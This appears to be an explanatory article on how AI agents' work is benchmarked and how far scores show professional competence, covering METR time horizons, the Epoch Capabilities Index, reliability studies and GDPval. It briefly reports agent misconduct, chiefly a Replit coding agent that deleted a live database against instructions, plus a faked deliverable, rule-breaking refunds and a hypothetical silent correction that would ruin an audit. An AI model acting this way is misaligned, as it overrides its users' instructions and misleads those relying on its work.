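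The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. If every Fable 5 project had used the full budget, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, more than the average project is worth. The actual cost was lower, since most projects stayed within the budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the 16% of deliverables that were good enough.

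### An automated client

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an agent that opens both deliverables in the relevant applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted this judge until it accepted about 3% of the work by four earlier models, close to the human figure. They then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
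|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it made progress look far greater than it was. To spot GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, for example, it would have needed to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes. Current agents are weak at using such software, so the judge shares some of the weaknesses of the agents it grades. The same could be true of GDPval-AA's model judges.

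### What freelance projects leave out

A client has to explain the job to a freelancer who is a stranger, so the brief contains much of the context that an employee would pick up from colleagues. The index therefore depends less on one organisation's habits than Epoch AI's tasks do, but it tests less of what makes a job in an organisation difficult. It includes a lot of design, video, audio and 3D work, so the automation rate isn't an estimate of the share of all remote work that agents can do.

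A perfect score would also be an unrealistic standard for people. If a second freelancer did all 240 projects, evaluators would probably prefer the original deliverable in some cases. Without results from second freelancers, nobody knows what rate an ordinary professional would achieve, though it is presumably well above 15.8%.

When tasks come from many fields, the time they take a person is a poor guide to how hard they are for an agent. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index they stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Current models can't transcribe music, which a professional can sometimes do quickly, but they can finish some coding and digital art tasks in minutes that would take a person hours.

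### Simulated organisations

Tests in a real organisation are hard to repeat because colleagues, files and priorities change. They can also expose confidential information or disrupt the work of people who depend on the result. Several groups have therefore built simulated organisations.

In *CoworkerBench* (2026), an agent takes over a position that someone has left. It inherits the previous holder's mailbox, conversations and files, but has no memory of them. The opening message names the organisation and position without saying what work needs doing. The agent has to start with a handbook that explains the organisation's systems and who has authority over what. It can ask colleagues questions or disagree with them. It signs off when it thinks the work is complete, and can't return afterwards. GDPval's tasks are precise requests, so they don't test whether an agent can find out what the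 job requires.

*AutoBuddy* (2026) also requires agents to find their own tasks, and grades the results more objectively. A language model fills in the details of an imaginary company, and the software then creates positions with their own access rights and a series of events. Code calculates the correct outcome from a rule. In one example, three training runs finish at an AI lab that allows comparisons only between runs trained on the same data. The agent can see the evidence and a colleague's request, but has to work out which comparisons are valid.

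Code supplies the answer, so a grader's taste can't affect it. But the method works only for decisions that designers can reduce to a rule, and it would be hard to write a rule for judging whether a graph is too crowded or a research question is worth pursuing. Epoch AI found that models were weakest at this kind of open-ended work.

*OfficeTown* (2026) gets its tasks from a simulation in which professionals delegate work to assistants, review the deliverables and request revisions. Their files and decisions shape later assignments, so a task can depend on an earlier commitment. The tasks are difficult for leading models, and training on data from the simulation also improves scores on other benchmarks.

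That improvement is encouraging because it suggests that models learn something that is useful outside the simulation. But, as with other benchmarks, the gains may not fully carry over to real work. For example, simulated colleagues may be more patient or predictable than people. Evaluators could check by running the same models in a simulation and on real tasks like Epoch AI's, to see whether the models that do better in one also do better in the other.

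## Measuring change over time

To show that agents have improved, an evaluator has to compare an older agent with a newer one under the same conditions. Benchmarks make this fairly easy, because anyone can run a new model on the old tasks. A higher score is good evidence that the new agent is better at those tasks. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, and scores no longer distinguish agents once they get nearly every task right.

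### From struggling to 98% in six months

Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game about building a deck of cards, by clicking on the screen. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models struggled to finish the game in spring 2026. Six months later, the best models won more than 90% of runs at the game's basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. A graph of these scores would show very fast progress followed by almost none, because a model that won every run would score only two percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

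On the game's hardest setting, however, the win rate is only 20% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Astra, and the other models hardly ever win. Top human players win an estimated 85%. Someone who tracked only this setting would have seen hardly any progress until the latest models, but it still leaves plenty of room to measure future ones.

Some benchmarks last longer. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out at the end of 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues on the organization's podcast that models only really saturated it two years later. He attributes this to the effort that went into it, since experts from different fields tested each other's questions to make sure they were hard for outsiders.

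Even before a benchmark saturates, a percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of progress. An agent that goes from 50% to 60% fails a fifth fewer tasks, while one that goes from 88% to 98% fails five-sixths fewer. The size of a gain also depends on how many hard tasks the designers included. Suppose an agent that already solves every easy task learns to solve half of the hard ones. It gains five points on a benchmark with 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, but 45 points if those proportions are reversed.

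*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that to judge whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, we need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis thinks no existing measure of AI capability meets this standard. METR and Epoch AI have each built a measure that avoids some of the problems with percentages.

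### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this approach to express AI's abilities in human terms, because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that there are typically about four human attempts per task, but that METR had to rely on an expert's value for 29% of the tasks. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

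log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on tasks that take a person t minutes, α is higher for agents that do better overall, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

If α is 3 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon drops to around 6 minutes. If a newer agent has an α of 3.6 and the same β, its 50% horizon is 64 minutes, twice as long. But its chance of success rises only from 50% to 65% on a 32-minute task, and from 9% to 15% on an eight-hour task. Doubling the horizon is a real improvement, but many tasks will turn out the same way as before.

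The formula assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer, and that each doubling of the time a person needs adds the same difficulty. It also treats METR's tasks as a sample from a wider set, so changing the sample changes what the horizon measures. METR (2026) acknowledged this in January when it expanded its sample to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours.

### A work week, with wide error bars

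METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with slightly under fourfold a year from 2019 through 2025.

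Estimates for such long tasks can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it. The set was also nearly saturated, and when an agent succeeds at almost every task, the results contain little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's task set at the time.

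Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models score near a benchmark's ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had reduced its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on those for older models.

Even so, forecasts made in this unit can be checked. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. If a work week is about 40 hours, the November result is near the higher figure, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

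### What the horizon leaves out

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

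METR points out that the people it times are new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well would often be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

The tasks are also mostly technical, precisely specified and scored by software. METR found that other fields show similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

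*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because the METR-style horizons are extrapolated from another index, and the companies' tasks are also different. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend, which suggests that progress on METR's tasks may overstate progress on messier work. Four months is too short to be confident about this.

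### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Wang and colleagues object to using human completion time at all, because it mixes the difficulty of a task with differences between people. If one task goes to a quick programmer and another to a slow one, the second will look harder even if it isn't. They prefer to count the distinct steps in an agent's log, as in their measure of autonomy. To check step counts as a measure of complexity, they had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task as more complex 82.6% of the time.

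METR's measure is easier to understand because people already know what an hour of work is. A manager can compare a four-hour horizon with the jobs on a team's list, but would struggle to use a complexity of 14. The steps come from what agents did, so they aren't completely independent of the agents either.

Differences in how long people take on tasks affect METR's results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

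However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best programmers. Their fast times would make the newest models' horizons too short, so progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

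Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI agents from the agents' results, and found that difficulty is closely related overall to how long the tasks take people. The exception is tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, where extra human time adds very little difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects comparisons with older models like GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes. It matters less for comparisons between current models, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

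Wang and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason to distrust exact horizons, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend on software tasks. Across different kinds of work, the time a task takes people is a much worse guide to how hard it is for agents. In the Remote Labor Index, for instance, agents did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

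The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks and doesn't use human times. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A benchmark's slope, a, describes how sharply scores on it rise with a model's capability, C. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, should score 50%. Software fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once.

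Here is how this would work for two imaginary benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Score on an old benchmark (D = 130) | Score on a new benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 169 | 98% | 71% |
| 174 | 99% | 80% |

The new benchmark separates the two stronger models better than the old one does. Scores from models tested on both show how much harder the new one is, so the index can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. A saturated benchmark remains useful because it helps place the older models on the index.

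In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, then Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch AI's "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, so Fable 5.2 was ahead of the trend, but one model is not enough to show that progress has sped up.

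The index assumes that a single number can describe how capable a model is. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at software gets one score that hides the difference. The index also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model, which is false if some models have seen the answers or if the designers have repaired the tasks between evaluations.

A single number works fairly well because benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across different fields. Epoch AI isn't sure why. The scores may reflect some general ability, like IQ in humans, or AI companies may work on many fields separately before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. If there is a general ability, a higher ECI suggests that agents have also improved at work that no benchmark covers. But if companies improve each field separately, the fields that nobody tests may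 be falling behind.

The ECI's unit is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a trade-off for combining so many benchmarks, since METR can give its results in hours only because it has timed people on its tasks. One solution is to convert the gap between models into time. On a version of the index for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scores 160, which is between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Mantell and Stewart therefore conclude that open-weight models are six to seven months behind. A gap in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, although some of the scores come from only a few tests.

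The logarithm of METR's time horizon was highly correlated with the ECI before METR's earlier set of tasks became saturated. The two measures therefore showed similar progress despite their different assumptions. But they are only partly independent, because both depend on tasks that are easy to score.

### Repeating a demonstration

Evaluators can also track progress by repeating the same demonstration with each new generation of agents. Carlini did this with his compiler, and only Opus 4.6's version could build Linux. The improvement is easy to see, but measuring its size would require keeping several conditions fixed.

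The agents being compared need the same goal and the same stopping rule. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, says on the Epoch AI podcast that Carlini seems to have stopped largely on a gut feeling that progress was stalling, and that the $20,000 cost may also have been a factor. If someone let a newer model run until it matched GCC's efficiency, the result would look better partly because of the different stopping point.

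Evaluators can give each agent the same budget in money, tokens or days. Which one they choose can change their conclusions, because a newer model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens.

During the project, Carlini worked out how to use GCC to find bugs in the Linux kernel. A newer agent given this method from the start would have an easier job than Opus 4.6 did.

An agent with internet access could now find Claude's finished compiler and copy parts of it. Cutting off internet access only partly solves this, since a newer model may have been trained on the code.

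These conditions rarely stay the same. People usually run demonstrations to find out what has become possible, so they improve everything they can. Anthropic changed the shopkeeping agent's model, tools and instructions together. Even when the game itself never changes, as with Pokémon Red, developers can improve the software that lets the model see the screen and press the buttons.

The best solution is to run the old and new models at the same time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this with people working alongside AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result comes from a single task and also reflects the participants'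 own skill, but it gives the difference between the two models in a unit people can understand.

The same design would work for agents on their own. If Opus 4.6 wrote a much better compiler today than it did in February, better scaffolds or information would probably be responsible. Only the gap between its result today and a newer model's would count as progress in the models. Running both models roughly doubles the cost of each demonstration, and it is possible only while the older model is still available.

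### What a first success adds

A first success at a new kind of task shows what agents can do that they couldn't do before, which a five-point rise in an index may not. For example, Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Solving one may be a mathematical discovery, whereas solving one more problem in a conventional benchmark raises the average slightly. Epoch AI chose problems that had a reasonable chance of requiring new ideas, so that any solution would be worth studying.

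The date of a first success can be misleading because it depends on when somebody first made a serious attempt. If nobody had tried to get agents to write a compiler before February 2026, readers couldn't have known whether the ability was new or a year old. But Carlini had given the task to earlier models, and because those models failed, the later success is evidence of change. Evaluators who want to track progress should publish failed attempts, including ones that look uninteresting at the time.

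### Tests that can keep up

Burnham thinks people worry too much about saturation. He argues on the Epoch AI podcast that even a benchmark on which models score 100% on the day of its release is valuable, because it gives a number in place of a vague impression of what AI can do. This is convincing as an argument about measuring what agents can do now, but such a benchmark can't track how far they progress afterward. It shows only that they had reached a certain level by a certain date.

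He also suggests that designers publish a small trial version before spending months on a full benchmark. If current models solve the trial tasks, the designers can move on to something harder.

Designers can also use a type of task that they can make harder almost indefinitely. Adamczewski's MirrorCode, like ProgramBench, asks an agent to reproduce a program without seeing its code. The programs could in principle range from a few lines of code to the largest software ever written, but models saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. The hardest program that models had definitely reproduced by then had about 16,000 lines, and Adamczewski guesses that reproducing it would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

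Reasoning benchmarks are usually text-only, quick for experts, easy to grade and within human experts' abilities. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends giving up at least one of these features, for example by including images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right.

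For work that can't be graded easily, the article proposes relying on professions that already judge it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. The article suggests that AI systems could also try to publish in a law review or to win a short-story contest or a best paper award at a machine learning conference.

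These tests have some advantages for measuring change. The judges' standards developed over decades, and nobody designed them around AI. Annual contests also have new problems, which no model can have memorised, and the human contestants' scores show roughly how hard those problems were. But contests can become saturated too, since a system that gets full marks cannot score any higher. And where judges often disagree, as at NeurIPS, a single prize or acceptance could be mostly luck, so to see a trend, evaluators would need to enter many pieces of work every year and report the rejections.

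## What the results say about professional competence

According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan called GDPval a key way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The article reported that leading models were approaching parity with professionals on many tasks. People easily shorten this to "AI is as good as a professional", which is a much stronger claim.

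Michael Kane's chain of inferences makes it easier to see what evidence the stronger claim needs. To get from an agent's deliverables to a decision about who should do the work, someone has to make four inferences:

1. from the deliverables to a score
2. from the score to performance on similar tasks
3. from similar tasks to the whole job
4. from the job to a decision, such as whether to use an agent in place of a contractor

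Even perfect grading wouldn't show that an agent can do the parts of a job that nobody tested.

### From the deliverables to a score

This inference is fairly strong for GDPval when experts judge the whole deliverable, although they often disagree with each other.

The claim also needs a threshold for "as good as". A win-or-tie rate of 50% sounds like parity, but ties count in the model's favour. Two equally good professionals would each win as often as they lose. If graders call a tie in a share t of comparisons, each professional's win-or-tie rate would be:

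(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

With ties in 10% of comparisons, a model on par with professionals would win or tie 55% of the time. Even a model that passes this threshold may make different kinds of mistakes from a person. Some of GPT-5's worst GDPval deliverables insulted a customer, and a worker who occasionally does that is not as good as one who wins equally often without doing so.

### From the score to similar tasks

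A score is a good guide to an agent's performance on similar tasks only if the agent would do about as well when someone repeats a task, rewords it or makes a small change to the software. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that the AI industry has no good definition of this kind of reliability and no good tools for measuring it.

The study they describe, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), borrows a definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four parts:

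- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had found free of errors. The agents did every task five times. The researchers also tested them with five rewordings of each task, tools that failed 20% of the time, and changes such as a different date format. After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

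Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents usually recovered when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed. On GAIA, they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, so a user might know that one answer in five is wrong without knowing which one to check.

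To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues take an agent's success rate p on each task and average this quantity over all the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

A task that the agent gets right every time scores 1. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent would therefore get a perfect score if it solved the same half of the tasks every time and always failed the rest. It would get zero if it solved each task in only half of its attempts.

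An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score for consistency. If a new model succeeds half the time at a task its predecessor always failed, it is better at the task, yet it scores 0 for consistency where its predecessor scored 1. Some of the slow progress in consistency may therefore be due to agents beginning to succeed at harder tasks.

The overall reliability score has other features that could hide progress. Agents score higher if they take the same steps each time, which matters to an auditor but not to a client who only wants a correct report. Most models were already close to the maximum for handling tool failures and format changes, so those components had little room to rise. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the score is constructed, but the problems with reworded instructions and undetected errors don't.

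Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately because capability guarantees it only at perfect accuracy. Below that, a user can plan around an agent that always fails at the same kind of task, but not around one that fails at random.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Several releases have since overtaken its newest models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't establish how reliable the best agents are now.

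### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much simpler problems. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set contains four versions of each of 136 problems. Models answered every question six times, without tools.

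The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. The researchers also used the six answers to each question to estimate how often a model would be right all 16 times if it answered each of the four versions four times. The average for the same five models was 86%.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
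| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last of these models are less than seven points apart when scored on one attempt, but 29 points apart when they have to be right every time.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The leading models do much better because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

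These failures would be hard to anticipate, even though repeated failures are usually easier to manage than random ones. When one of the better models had trouble with a family, it usually failed on just one of the four versions and got the other three right every time. A user who had seen it succeed on those three would have no reason to expect trouble with the fourth.

People answered the original version of each problem correctly 91% of the time, less often than the leading models, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed problems that fewer than three of four people solved. They didn't ask people to answer all 16 times, so the study can't show that models are less reliable than people. It does show that a model can succeed 97% of the time on one attempt and still be quite inconsistent.

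The questions also aren't typical of what people ask, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Error rates on ordinary questions are therefore probably lower. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points, caused 73% of the wrong answers. These errors would matter a lot for reading a floor plan but very little for drafting a contract.

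### Twenty steps in a row

As with the requirements of a rubric, small error rates add up when a task has many steps that depend on each other. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

This calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. People make plenty of mistakes in long projects too, but they reread their work, test it and show it to colleagues. If the agent finds and fixes some of its errors before moving on, the result changes a lot:

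| Share of errors the agent fixes | Effective success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

An agent's ability to recognise its own mistakes can matter as much as how rarely it makes them. The GAIA result on undetected errors is therefore more worrying than a small fall in accuracy would be. Mollick saw a similar problem with the poetry course, where Fable 5.2 didn't notice its own mistakes.

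### From similar tasks to the job

An agent that could reliably do any task like those in GDPval would have shown only that it can complete precise, self-contained requests, as the GDPval paper acknowledges. Most jobs also involve working out what needs to be done.

Hua and colleagues use research on how people work to explain what self-contained tasks leave out. Edwin Hutchins studied teams navigating ships and found that what each member knows and can do depends on their position in the team and the instruments in front of them. The knowledge needed to steer the ship is spread across people, tools and records. Similarly, reviewing a grant application from a prepared folder is different work from searching a whole archive for the evidence, because whoever prepared the folder has already decided what is relevant.

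Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down. An experienced bookkeeper may know that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. Including this fact in a benchmark's instructions removes the need to know it in advance, but leaving it out makes the task unfair to anyone new to the company, human or AI.

Benchmarks also rarely test interaction with other people. Hua and colleagues cite Paul Carlile, who studied how knowledge passes between groups. Sometimes passing on the information is enough, but sometimes the groups interpret the same facts differently and somebody has to translate. The hardest cases are those in which one group's new knowledge imposes costs on another. If an engineer finds that a part is unsafe, the news is useful to the safety team but means an expensive delay for the factory manager. Writing a clear report about the part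 is a self-contained task, but getting the factory to stop using it depends on other people.

Professionals are also accountable for their work and may lose money, a licence or a job if it goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues describe agents and chatbots that caused trouble after release, including a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions not to and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They also cite a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell people. An employer who hands work to an agent therefore remains responsible for it, and usually needs a person who understands the work well enough to take that responsibility. Better models may cause fewer accidents, but accountability depends on law and custom as well as skill, so no task score can show that an agent is accountable.

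A job also involves deciding which tasks to do, in what order, and when to stop. The same task can require different things in different jobs. Hua and colleagues give the example of compiling a table of numbers from a set of reports. An analyst might do this as the last step of a study, while an auditor might do it to check whether the reports are right. An agent that corrected an inconsistent figure without saying so might help the analyst but would ruin the audit.

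The tasks that make up an occupation also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* notes that tasks such as writing, summarising and scheduling appear in many jobs, so the boundaries between occupations are imprecise. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, over a quarter of the work that staff in business roles did with Codex, OpenAI's agent, was engineering or coding. If agents take over some of an accountant's tasks, the accountant may start writing software or spend more time with clients. By the time an agent can do everything O*NET lists for accountants today, accountants may be doing other work that it can't do.

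### Why exams work better for people

Employers hire people based on exams, short interviews and samples of past work, which leave out many of the same things as benchmarks and demonstrations. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more evidence from an agent.

Human abilities, unlike those of AI agents, tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also read a chart, count the people in a meeting and recognise an angry client, so the exam doesn't have to test these abilities. Many professions also require years of supervised practice before they let anyone work alone.

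Models' strengths differ from people's. Kelly and colleagues compared how accurate people and models were on 19 kinds of simple question and found a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models were among their least accurate on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered partly different sets of questions, all of which the researchers had written to make models fail. Even so, it is direct evidence that what is hard for a person is a poor guide to what is hard for a model. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Anyone would infer a great deal about a human mathematician who did this, but the same inference about a model could easily be wrong.

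Tests of agents can still be useful, but they have to check things that an examiner could take for granted when testing people.

### From the job to a decision

Whether to give an agent a task depends on what happens when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person, who reviews the output before anyone uses it, and agents whose output takes effect immediately. They think this distinction explains why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their uneven reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

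A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose each good result is worth $100, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and each failure costs L dollars. Ignoring the price of the agent, the average gain from letting it work alone is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × L

Without checking, the average gain per task is positive as long as a failure costs less than $900. If a person can catch every failure for $20 per task, the average gain is $70 whatever a failure would have cost, so checking is worthwhile once a failure costs more than $200. A company that uses the agent to draft internal summaries might reasonably skip the checks, while one that uses it to issue refunds might check everything.

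A manager can't make this decision from the 90% figure alone. Failures cost some companies more than others, so even an ideal benchmark couldn't tell a manager what they would cost a particular company, although evaluators could help by reporting how serious the failures were. In the τ-bench tests, the best recent models broke rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was still getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much.

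### Whether GDPval predicts use

If GDPval measures something important about professional work, people should use models more for the kinds of work where GDPval scores improve. OpenAI tested this in its December 2026 study of business demand. The study covers customers on two OpenAI business plans from April 20 to November 22, a period in which OpenAI released three families of models.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. For 19 types of department, such as engineering or sales, the researchers compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with the growth in the advanced models' share of use. That share tended to grow faster in departments with larger benchmark gains, with a correlation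 of 0.34.

This is a modest relationship. The squared correlation is 0.12, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. The rest comes from other causes or from chance.

The correlation is also very uncertain, because 19 departments are few. The usual way to get a margin of error is to convert the correlation, r, to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

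z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 0.354

On this scale, the standard error is 1/√(19 − 3), or 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.84. Converting back gives correlations from −0.14 to 0.69. The data are therefore compatible with a strong relationship or with none. With a correlation of 0.34, the interval would exclude zero only if the sample had about 34 departments or more.

The true correlation could be stronger than 0.34, because noise in the benchmark scores or the usage figures would tend to weaken the measured correlation. OpenAI's researchers reasonably conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast use but don't account for everything that influences it.

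Greater use also doesn't show that a model does better work. A department might use a model more because its manager encourages it, because the new model is the default, or because the work needs several attempts. The data come from OpenAI's own customers, and OpenAI also designed the benchmark and sells the models. This doesn't make the result wrong, and a company with a commercial interest might have preferred to publish a higher number. But an independent study comparing scores with how much of the agents' work companies accept without major changes would be better evidence.

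Other usage data have the same limitation. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports from OpenAI's records that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. By the researchers' automated estimate, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. People would probably not keep handing over such long tasks if the results were worthless. Still, the data don't show whether Codex did the tasks well. In June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025, but this doesn't show whether the company got any more legal work done.

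Differences between companies are another reason to doubt that benchmark scores alone explain how much AI is used. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of business customers generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical customers in June, up from 2.6 times in January. All these customers can buy the same models, so the gap must come from something other than benchmark scores, such as the kind of work they do or how they organise it.

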